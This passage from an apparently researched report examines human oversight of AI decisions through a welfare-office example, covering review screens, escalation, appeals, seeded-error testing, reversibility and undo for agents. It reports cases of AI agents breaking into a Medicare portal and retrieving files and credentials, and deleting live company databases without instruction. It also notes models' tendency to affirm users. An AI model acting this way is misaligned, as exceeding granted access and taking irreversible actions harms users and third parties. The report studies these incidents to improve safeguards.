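The effect of training is harder to assess because physicians in both arms of the nudge trial were trained. According to its registry entry, the trial required every physician to have had at least ten hours of instruction in using a language model. The trial therefore shows that the nudge can add something to training, but not whether the nudge would work without training.

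### Explanations

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis from the *AutoAnalysis* team, found that neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. This gave reason to doubt researchers' long-standing hope that an AI that explained itself would be easier to correct. The meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The losses appeared in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed greater gains.

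Most of those experiments used older AI, but a newer meta-analysis found something similar about explanations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments with 4,589 participants. People did better with an AI that explained its output than with no AI, but not much better than with an AI that gave only its output. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

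An explanation can make people agree with the AI more often without helping them spot its mistakes. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode and corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. In a welfare office, explanations like these might lead reviewers to override fewer correct recommendations, but they would not protect more claimants from having their benefits wrongly stopped.

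The format of an AI's explanation can affect how accurate reviewers are. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

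Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures give only limited support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain output. The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), which accounts for some of the gain. One analysis that adjusted for the AI's accuracy still found a benefit, but another, limited to cases where every format was equally right or wrong, did not.

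The ranked list was clearly worse for catching errors. When the AI's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed that choice 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

The same kind of explanation can help with one task and not another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested several displays on visual puzzles and on verbal logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was wrong 40% of the time. The table shows how often people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one:

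| Display | Visual puzzles | Verbal logic |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | – | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 16.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | Not tested | 36.2% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Each group had only 20 people, and the differences on the visual puzzles were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, people with AI-written explanations were 72.5% accurate, better than the AI alone, but they failed to correct more than half of its errors. In a separate experiment with 27 people, explanations of visual puzzles increased confidence without improving accuracy.

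The effort of checking may explain the difference. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. A reader can follow a written argument and find the step that fails, but she may still have to compare all the shapes in a visual puzzle after reading an explanation of the answer.

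For the welfare department, "the deposits suggest employment" is a poor explanation because the caseworker has to repeat the whole analysis to check it. An explanation such as "We counted €1,900 on 3 May as salary", with a link to that line of the bank statement, takes seconds to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research on chatbots that supports linking to evidence. In that research, explanations made people rely on answers more, while sources helped them reject wrong ones.

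### Displayed uncertainty

An organisation can use the AI's confidence to choose cases for review without showing it to the reviewer. Showing it changes how people respond, but often doesn't improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Hedged language made people accept fewer answers overall, also without improving accuracy.

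Showing reviewers a high certainty percentage can also make them more confident in their own decisions, as it did in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Explaining why the AI was uncertain, or why it had reached its verdict, made no difference to their confidence. If the AI mistakes a tax refund for a salary with 99% certainty, the caseworker may become more confident in a wrong decision.

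Showing uncertainty might also make a caseworker rely on the AI more, by making her doubt herself. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a small study, people were less confident in their decisions when the display included uncertainty. In another part of the study, people with less confidence accepted more of the AI's suggestions. The study did not directly test whether showing uncertainty increases reliance on the AI.

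A specific warning about the AI's weak spots may be more useful than a percentage. Gor and colleagues cite research in which people made better decisions about relying on an AI when they were shown where and why it might fail than when they were given generic explanations. The people who oversaw the grading AI in the workshops by Faas and colleagues wanted this kind of information. They preferred to use what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find unjustified marks rather than check every test. The workshops did not measure whether this information helped them catch more errors.

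### A case screen for the welfare department

The caseworker's screen could show the items below in this order. "Tested" means someone has tried the item or something similar in an experiment, usually with a different task. None of these experiments involved welfare caseworkers.

| Item | Status | Reason to include it, or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement and claimant's reply, before any AI output | Tested | Sources helped people reject wrong chatbot answers, but radiologists followed wrong suggestions with the scan in view |
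| Box for the caseworker's own decision and reason | Tested, with mixed results | It helped trainee teachers, but not people classifying heart sounds |
| AI's recommendation, saved before the caseworker enters hers | Untested for catch rate | It stops the AI from copying her answer |
| Deposit that led to the stop, linked to the bank statement | Tested in part | Explanations help most when they are quick to check; nobody has tested this link |
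| Warning from a separate system about this case | Tested | It improved physicians' reasoning when combined with a general accuracy notice |
| Current list of the AI's known mistakes | Tested in part | Showing where an AI may fail has helped, but a list updated from each week's errors is untested |
| Error rate from the latest audit, with its date | Untested by itself | An old figure could make her trust a failing AI |
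| Evidence from outside the AI's data, such as a tax office letter | Untested for catch rate | It can reveal an error that the AI and the caseworker would both make |
| "Confirm" and "cancel" buttons that take equal effort | Tested | People corrected an AI less often when the correction took extra work |

The department should leave the AI's confidence off the screen until its own tests show that it helps.

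Items that work well separately may not work well together on one screen. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* notes that researchers have rarely studied how different kinds of AI information affect decisions when shown together. Nine items may also be too many for a ten-minute review, and a caseworker who skims them all could miss the bank statement that matters most.

The department can test this by randomly giving some caseworkers the new screen and others the old one, then planting errors among their files. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%, it would need about 390 planted errors for each screen, and more if a few caseworkers reviewed most of them. It should also count how many correct stops each group overturns, because a screen full of warnings could raise the catch rate by making caseworkers overturn more stops, whether correct or not.

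## Moving a doubtful case upward and stopping the system

Even with a good screen, a caseworker will sometimes get a case she can't decide. Suppose the AI recommends stopping a payment because it has labelled a €1,900 deposit as salary. The claimant replies that friends raised the money online for a funeral. The bank statement supports this, but no rule specifies whether crowdfunded money counts as income. The caseworker needs to escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more authority or expertise.

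### The route for one case

Assume the welfare department has moved its caseworkers' deadline to Tuesday at 5 p.m., which leaves a day before the payment file closes on Wednesday at 6 p.m. Its escalation rule could look like this:

| Level | Trigger | Who receives the case | What they may do | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evidence conflicts, no rule covers the case, or the claimant could lose her home | Entitlement team leader or named deputy | Confirm, cancel or hold the stop; ask for more evidence | Wednesday, noon | The case moves to level 2 |
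| 2 | Level 1 has not answered, or the case needs a new rule | Head of service or named deputy | The same, and issue a temporary rule | Wednesday, 4 p.m. | The payment continues, and the case returns to level 2 on Monday |

On Tuesday afternoon the caseworker sends up the whole file and asks whether money that friends give for a funeral counts as income. The team leader is on leave and the deputy is in meetings. At noon on Wednesday the software moves the case to the head of service, who decides that such gifts don't count and cancels the stop at half past three. She also issues a temporary rule that lets the next caseworker with a similar file decide it herself.

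A rule telling caseworkers to escalate "when in doubt" would be weaker. It would miss the errors caseworkers make confidently, just as referring cases when the AI is uncertain misses the AI's confident errors. Nervous staff would also escalate far more cases than confident staff. Two of the level 1 triggers don't depend on how the caseworker feels about the file.

The people at each level also need enough power to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so. A team leader who answers for wrongful stops but can't hold a payment is in this position.

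### Proceeding or waiting

When nobody answers in time, the department can either follow the AI's recommendation and stop the payment, or wait and keep paying. The better default depends on whether wrongly stopping a payment does more harm than wrongly continuing one.

Suppose 30% of escalated stops are wrong, a wrongful stop does €5,000 of harm, and each fortnightly payment is €350. Stopping the payment when nobody has answered the escalation does an average of €1,500 of harm per case (0.3 × 5,000). Waiting one pay period costs an average of €245 (0.7 × 350), even if the department never recovers the money. With the same harm and payment amounts, waiting is better whenever the chance that the stop is wrong exceeds about 6.5%.

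But the cost of waiting grows with every payment, and by the seventh it would exceed the cost of having stopped payment at the start. A default of waiting therefore needs a deadline by which a named manager has to decide.

Waiting for a person to review a case can itself cause harm. If the AI recommends an emergency payment to someone with no food, waiting leaves her hungry. If an AI in a hospital recommends urgent treatment for sepsis and no doctor responds, the delay could kill the patient. For each kind of action, an organisation should choose the default that does less harm when nobody responds. A later section covers the same choice for AI agents that request permission to run dangerous commands.

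Escalation can also weaken a check unintentionally. If every stop needs a caseworker's approval, the check is what Baum and Laux call a gate. But if escalated stops go through automatically after 24 hours without an answer, it becomes a switch for the most doubtful cases. A busy team leader could then clear her queue by ignoring it. The department should log an unanswered case as a failure of the oversight point, not as a confirmed stop.

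### Second opinions and arbitration

A second reviewer helps only with the errors that the first one missed. If the first catches a share d₁ of the errors, and the second catches a share m of those that remain, together they catch:

**d₁ + (1 − d₁) × m**

If each caseworker catches half the errors and they work independently, the pair catches 75%. But if the second caseworker sees that her colleague has confirmed the stop, and therefore accepts four in five of the errors she would otherwise have caught, m falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the pair catches only 55%. That is five percentage points more than one caseworker would catch alone, for twice the staff time.

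These figures are invented, but the effect is plausible. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists did much worse when they saw a wrong suggestion that they believed came from an AI. A colleague's verdict could have a similar effect and may also be awkward to overturn. This is why the caseworker in the funeral case sent up a question without her own opinion.

Hiding the first verdict on the screen may not be enough, because the senior caseworker knows it before she opens the file. On the department's map, she receives only stops that a caseworker has confirmed. The department could also send her some files where the caseworker cancelled the stop.

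The department also has to decide what happens when two reviewers disagree. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and disagreements go to arbitration, by a third reader or in a group discussion. The table compares arbitration with simpler rules, assuming independent caseworkers who each catch 50% of wrong stops and overturn 2% of correct ones, and an arbitrator who is right about 80% of the disputed files.

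| Rule | Wrong stops cancelled | Correct stops cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| One caseworker decides | 50% | 2% |
| Either of two may cancel | 75% | 4% |
| Both must agree to cancel | 25% | 0.04% |
| An arbitrator settles disagreements | 65% | 0.8% |

Arbitration does better than a single caseworker on both measures. If 40 in every 1,000 stops are wrong, the arbitrator would receive about 58 files per 1,000, few enough that she could spend more time on each. She would not receive the quarter of wrong stops that both caseworkers confirmed. She should see both caseworkers' reasons, but not their names or ranks.

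### Appeals by the people affected

Appeals can correct errors that no reviewer has seen. If the AI's confidence score is high and the department's referral rule leaves the case with the AI, the claimant may be the first person to notice the error. She also knows things that are not in the file, such as why her friends sent her money. Her legal right to contest a decision is useful only if she knows what to contest. The Government of Canada's 2024 proposals kept a duty to give clients a meaningful explanation of how and why the department made a decision.

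An appeal usually comes after the harm has begun, so it can shorten the harm but rarely prevents it. It should go to someone who had no part in the original decision, just as a second reviewer should not see the first verdict, so that the new judgment is independent.

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private and cover many older Americans, often require approval before a patient can have a treatment. According to KFF, a health policy research group, insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not an AI was involved.

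These reversals amount to about 9.6% of all refusals. The overall share of reversible refusals would also be 9.6% if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, but about 82% if those refusals were as weak as the appealed ones. The true share is probably somewhere between, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but the appeal figures alone aren't enough to narrow the range. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. The doctor may have sent a document that was missing the first time.

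A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate. People may not know they can appeal, may be too ill to appeal, or may give up because the process takes more effort than the money seems worth. In the welfare office, one fault can both cause an error and hide it. If the department's messages go to an old address, the claimant misses the chance to explain her deposit and then misses the letter about her right to appeal.

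The department could find these errors by extending its random audits to stops that nobody appealed. It should also compare appeal rates between groups. If seasonal workers appeal half as often as other claimants, that alone may explain their low number of successful appeals.

### Why the override rate can mislead

Many organisations track how often reviewers override the AI, because the figure is easy to collect. But it mixes good overrides with bad ones. Suppose three teams each review 10,000 stops, of which 400 are wrong:

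| Team | Wrong stops cancelled | Correct stops cancelled | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 400 | 0 | 4% |
| Finds half the errors | 200 | 200 | 4% |
| Cancels stops at random | 16 | 384 | 4% |

All three teams have the same override rate. The first team prevents 400 wrongful stops, while the third does far more harm than good if both kinds of error are equally bad.

Changes in the override rate over time are just as ambiguous. If 4% of an AI's stops are wrong, a team that catches 50% of those errors and overturns 2% of correct stops would have an override rate of 3.9%. If the rate later falls to about 2.5%, the AI may have improved, so that only 1% of its stops are wrong. Or the AI may be no better, and the team may now be catching only 15% of its errors.

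An override rate of zero, or a sudden jump in the rate, still deserves an investigation. The department can also recheck a sample of overrides to see how many were wrong, but that wouldn't reveal the system's errors that caseworkers confirmed.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Seeded errors can show how many mistakes reviewers miss. Airport security uses them too, with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. The welfare department could run a similar test in five steps:

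1. Collect real mistakes from successful appeals and audits, change the names and dates, and have two experts agree on the right answer.
2. Add these files to caseworkers' normal queues, along with some files where the AI's recommendation is known to be correct.
3. Tell staff that tests take place, but not when or in which files.
4. Record whether each caseworker noticed the error and whether she cancelled the stop. The radiation therapist who pointed out every error aloud and then approved every scan shows why both matter.
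5. Remove the test files before the payment file closes, so that they can't affect a real claimant.

Suppose caseworkers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors. The catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. If they caught 80 of 200, the estimate would still be 40%, but the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%. Either interval would be wider if a few caseworkers reviewed most of the files, because the results would reflect those caseworkers' habits.

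The width of the interval affects the referral rule. With the earlier costs, a review is worthwhile when the chance that a stop is wrong is above about 2.2% if the catch rate is 54%, or above about 4.2% if it is 28%. The department has 1,500 stops that each have a 4% chance of being wrong, which is between those two limits, so a test with 50 seeded errors can't show whether caseworkers should review them.

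The test also gives a rough estimate of how many errors caseworkers missed. If they correctly cancelled 80 real stops in the same period, a catch rate of 40% implies that about 200 wrong stops reached them and that they missed about 120. Allowing for the uncertainty in the catch rate, they could have missed anywhere from about 70 to 210.

This estimate assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Errors found through appeals may be easier to spot than those nobody has found. Frequent seeding can also distort the result, because caseworkers who find a mistake in every tenth file will look harder than usual. And if managers punish staff for missed errors, staff may protect themselves by cancelling every doubtful stop. This would show up as a rise in wrongful overrides of the correct files in the test.

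Seeded cases can test the escalation route too. While the team leader is on leave, the department could plant a file that no rule covers and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can decide it.

### Who can suspend the system

Cancelling a wrong stop doesn't prevent the AI from making the same mistake again. Someone with the power to suspend the system therefore needs to see overrides, complaints, successful appeals and signs of drift, which is a change in an AI's accuracy as the cases or the data change. For example, the AI might start misreading a bank's statements after the bank rewords them.

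A numerical trigger helps, because otherwise each person may assume that the problem is not yet serious enough to stop the system. Suppose the AI recommends 200 stops a week because of one type of deposit, and caseworkers normally cancel eight of them (4%). By chance alone, cancellations would reach 16 in fewer than 1% of weeks. The data analyst could suspend stops based on that type of deposit whenever cancellations reach 16. If she watches 30 types, she will get a false alarm about every five weeks, which is tolerable if each suspension lasts a day and payments continue in the meantime.

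This trigger fails if caseworkers stop noticing the errors, because cancellations would then stay low. The department should set separate triggers for complaints, successful appeals and the results of tests that use deliberately planted errors.

The power to suspend the AI should belong to someone whose targets don't depend on keeping it running. Volume targets like those in the Robodebt scheme would give a manager a reason to keep a faulty system going. The department also needs a plan for working without the AI, or managers will hesitate to switch it off. One sensible arrangement lets a fairly junior analyst suspend part of the system immediately but requires the head of service to approve restarting it.

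Reports can also get lost between the office and the software team. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor communication between frontline operators and developers. In the welfare department, this officer could check each month whether anyone answered the caseworkers' reports and what changed as a result.

Formal routes for escalating a case or stopping the system work only if people use them. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among the people around an AI system than on the relationship between the AI and its designated reviewer. She describes relationships among professionals, between professionals and developers, and between professionals and the people their decisions affect.

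Banks expects AI to weaken the first relationship. A confident risk score or a fluent answer may make a professional less likely to ask a colleague for advice. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. She suggests that people who get used to this affirmation may become less tolerant of criticism from colleagues. For the second relationship, she wants developers to study how professionals work together as well as interview individual experts. She also wants professionals to help curate data and monitor models.

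This argument is theoretical, and the study of language models was not about caseworkers. But the argument identifies a weakness that the department's table of levels and deadlines can't fix. A caseworker who has never met the data analyst may not bother to report a pattern. The argument is compatible with independent second opinions, because reviewers can judge a file separately and then discuss it. The department could test Banks's prediction by comparing how often caseworkers consult each other before and after it introduces the AI.

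### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it discovered a way into the non-public part of the system, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

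Emails released to the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in Australian time:

| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 days |
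| The agency's staff see the email | 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | Nine days after the email | 4 days |

Most of the first delay occurred because nobody had noticed the break-in, so it couldn't be escalated. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs, after a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face.

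The next 29 days were a delay in escalation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company wanted to finish investigating first and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

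The first report was unreliable despite the wait. According to the 10 September email to Services Australia, OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. In a statement 18 days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Meanwhile, the agency didn't know about the weakness, so it could not fix it.

OpenAI also chose a poor route by sending the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia then spent several days checking whether the vulnerability was real. That is a sensible first step with a tip from a stranger, but this one came from the company whose own AI had used the vulnerability.

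The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, concludes that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. It also criticises the government's own arrangements, which worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify a novel incident of this kind. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early. In the terms of the welfare department's table, the government had escalation levels and recipients but no trigger that fitted this incident.

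The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. A planned regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not notify the government "rapidly".

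That word would need a specific time limit to work as a deadline. The GDPR's rule on personal data breaches is one model. An organisation generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator, and can send further details later. A similar rule would have addressed OpenAI's reason for waiting, because the first report would not have had to be complete.

If the same limit had applied to the portal and had run from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard about the break-in by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after it happened. OpenAI could have shortened the rest of the delay only by noticing sooner what its agent was doing.

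## Which outcomes can be undone, and for how long

Suppose the welfare department wrongly stops a claimant's payment in March, discovers the mistake in June and changes her status back to "eligible". Its records now look as though nothing happened, but she has gone three months without the money, borrowed to buy food and lost her flat.

### Four meanings of "reversible"

Reversing this stop in payments could mean that a caseworker changes the record back, that the department restarts the payments, that it compensates the loss with back pay, or that it returns the claimant to the position she was in before. By June, the last of these is no longer possible.

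| Wrong outcome | Change the record back | Undo the action | Compensate the loss | Return the person to their earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loan | Yes | Yes, if the lender still offers the loan | Mostly, by covering the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere | Only if the house they wanted is still for sale |
| Stopped benefit | Yes | Yes, by restarting payments | Mostly, with back pay, fees and interest | Usually in the first days, but not after an eviction |
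| Night in jail | Yes, where the law lets a court erase it | No, release only ends the detention | Partly, with money | No |
| Missed cancer | Yes, in the scan report | Partly, by starting treatment late | Partly, with damages | Only if the cancer has not progressed |
| Deleted database | Yes, by listing it again, even if it is empty | Only with a complete backup | Partly, with refunds and payment for lost business | Only if the outage did no lasting damage |
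| Military strike on the wrong building | Yes, in the target database | No | Partly for the building, not for the dead | No |

Someone can correct the record in all six cases, even after a strike that killed people. An organisation that measures undone harm by counting corrected records will therefore overestimate it.

The distinction also affects official risk ratings. An official answering the reversibility question in Canada's impact assessment could rate a stopped benefit differently depending on which column she had in mind. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told departments to pick the lowest-scoring option whenever they did not know an answer. A department that had never checked whether it could repair a wrongful stop would therefore have received the same score as one that knew it could.

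### The correction window

The formula for errors prevented treats a correction as either in time or too late. In practice, harm often builds up over weeks, and a late correction can still repair part of it. A second formula accounts for this:

**Expected loss = p × S × (1 − r(t))**

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, and S is the harm if nobody ever corrects it. The last term, r(t), is the share of that harm the organisation can still repair if the correction comes at time t. The correction window is the period when r(t) is above zero.

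Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 4% of stops are wrong and the full harm of a wrongful stop is €5,000. These figures and the repair percentages below are invented. One week after the missed payday, the claimant has lost one payment of €350. The department sends it and covers her bank's late fee, which repairs 90% of the harm. After three months, she has missed seven payments and lost her flat. The department can still send the back pay, but this repairs only 30% of the harm.

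| Correction comes after | r(t) | Loss per wrongful stop | Expected loss per stop | Expected loss over 10,000 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.9 | €500 | €20 | €200,000 |
| Three months | 0.3 | €3,500 | €140 | €1,400,000 |

Correcting errors after one week instead of three months cuts the loss by 86%. If corrections still took three months, the department would have to reduce the AI's error rate from 4% to below 0.6% to get the same result.

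The table assumes that the department eventually corrects every error. If it corrects half of them after three months and never finds the rest, the expected loss rises from €140 to €170 per stop.

The repairable share is also the hardest figure to measure. The department could interview people whose payments it has restored and ask what they lost that the back pay did not cover. An average of their losses would hide the claimants who need the fastest corrections, since someone with two months' rent in savings may get through a missed payment unharmed, while someone with no savings may default the same day.

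### Holding a decision or correcting it later

Holding every decision until someone has checked it avoids the loss from errors but delays the correct decisions too. If D is the cost of delaying a correct decision, and the hold is long enough to find the errors, holding is cheaper when:

**p × S × (1 − r(t)) > (1 − p) × D**

For a stop held over one payday, D is at most the €350 that the department pays to someone who no longer qualifies. If the department normally takes three months to correct an error, it should hold any stop with more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. In the earlier example with four risk bands, that means the 1,500 riskiest stops. If the department corrects errors within a week, the limit rises to about 41%, and it should hold none of them.

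After the AI makes its recommendation on Monday, no money moves until the payment file closes on Wednesday evening, so holding a decision for two days to check it takes only staff time.

D also has to include any harm the hold does to the person. If a judge postpones the decision about releasing a defendant, he spends the night in jail anyway, and a two-week hold on a loan application may make the applicant lose the house, just as a refusal would.

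### Ways to keep a decision correctable

A provisional decision becomes final only after the person has had a chance to object. For example, a benefits department could write to a claimant that it intends to stop her payments in four weeks, and keep paying her until then. If it stopped the payments first and called the decision provisional, she would already be without the money by the time she could object.

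A waiting period delays an action so that anyone with the authority can cancel it. It has to last longer than people take to notice a mistake. If most claimants discover that their benefits have been stopped only when the money fails to arrive, a waiting period that ends the day before the payment is due will protect few of them.

Automatic reinstatement during an appeal shortens t. A claimant who appeals in the first week gets her payments back while the appeal is pending, so she doesn't lose her flat because the appeal is slow. If appeals take three months and four in five succeed, then with the figures above, reinstatement prevents an average of €2,400 of harm per appeal. It costs an average of €490 per appeal in payments to people who lose, assuming the department recovers none of that money. Reinstatement does not help claimants who do not appeal.

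Small first batches limit how many people an unknown fault can affect. If a new version of the AI got a fifth of its stops wrong, trying it on 100 cases would harm 20 people, while using it on all 10,000 would harm 2,000. The department would have to wait to find the first batch's errors before releasing the next, which could take months if it relied on appeals.

Limits on spending or scope reduce S. The department might let the AI cut a payment by up to €50 but require a caseworker for any larger cut. If the AI can make the same cut every fortnight, the department also needs a limit on the total.

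Backups let an organisation restore lost data, and rollback returns a system to an earlier state. Both need testing before anyone relies on them. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes how a coding agent wiped the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs a course platform, after trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after the owner paid for faster support. He then added backups in more places, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, none of which changed the agent.

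### Undo for AI agents

Software can always cut an agent's context (the information it is working from) back to an earlier point. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that changes to the outside world may be only partly reversible. For example, if an agent has sent an email, cutting back its context can remove the record of sending it, but the recipient still has the email.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its software environment to a checkpoint, but keeps a memory of earlier attempts for the agent to use when it tries again. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also returns to a checkpoint, and adds compensating actions for effects that have already taken hold, such as cancelling a hotel booking, where such actions exist.

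*POLAR* (2026) checks whether an action can be reversed before the agent takes it. It searches for a series of steps that would reverse the action and rejects the action if it scores too low on reversibility. It contrasts this with STRATUS, an earlier system that keeps a stack of completed actions for an "undo agent" to reverse. With a stack, people can audit the recovery steps only after the original action has happened.

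Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | Restoring the exact earlier state | Act, then notify a person |
| R2 | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
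| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible, for example after a disclosure | Never act autonomously |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting can already restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The third condition is why stopped benefits become harder to undo. Once the landlord has acted on the missed rent, the department can't restore the claimant's position from its own records.

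Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents use, such as functions for editing files or querying databases. They placed 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. Any tool the system doesn't recognise goes into R4, the reverse of Canada's instruction to choose the lowest score when in doubt. The ratings are drafts and open to reasonable disagreement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI, only about half of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 were higher.

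An undo that appears to succeed can destroy other work. In experiments with real software, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. When the test software restored a saved copy of the file to undo the agent's edit, it erased the colleague's work every time. A more selective method removed only the agent's edit, but it left the file unchanged when both had edited the same line. Similarly, a welfare department that rolled its whole database back to Monday would lose every change of address made on Tuesday.

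The same command can also have different results in different settings. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not Safari. These tests were small and deliberately chosen, so they don't show how often undo fails in practice. They are still good reason for an organisation to test its own undo procedure, including after someone else has made a later change, before it lets an agent act alone.

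### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident register.

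Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, describes the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account, and sent a delete command straight to Railway's API.

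Someone who deleted the same data through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the programming interface had no such delay. The command also made the backups appear to be gone.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway initially indicated it could not recover the data. PocketOS's founder started rebuilding what he could from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway then recovered the database. The OECD entry lists significant data loss, but Abdelwahab writes that the customer got everything back. Railway now delays deletions through the programming interface by 48 hours too, and delays deleting the backups.

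This deletion would not belong in Waghmare and Sufi's R1 class even if the recovery were complete, because PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help. The recovery also did not undo the 30 hours that PocketOS's customers spent without their usual system.

Two other Railway customers had less success. About two weeks before the PocketOS recovery, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong storage volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention the company's own disaster backups. After the PocketOS recovery, docrocket-mad asked Railway to search those backups for business records deleted from inside a database (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). According to the accepted reply, the backups did not cover this kind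 of deletion because the storage volume was intact. The customer had saved a snapshot of what remained and was trying to recover the records from it.

Before an organisation lets an agent delete things, it needs to know which kinds of deletion its backups cover, who can restore the data and how long that takes.

### The strike on the school in Minab

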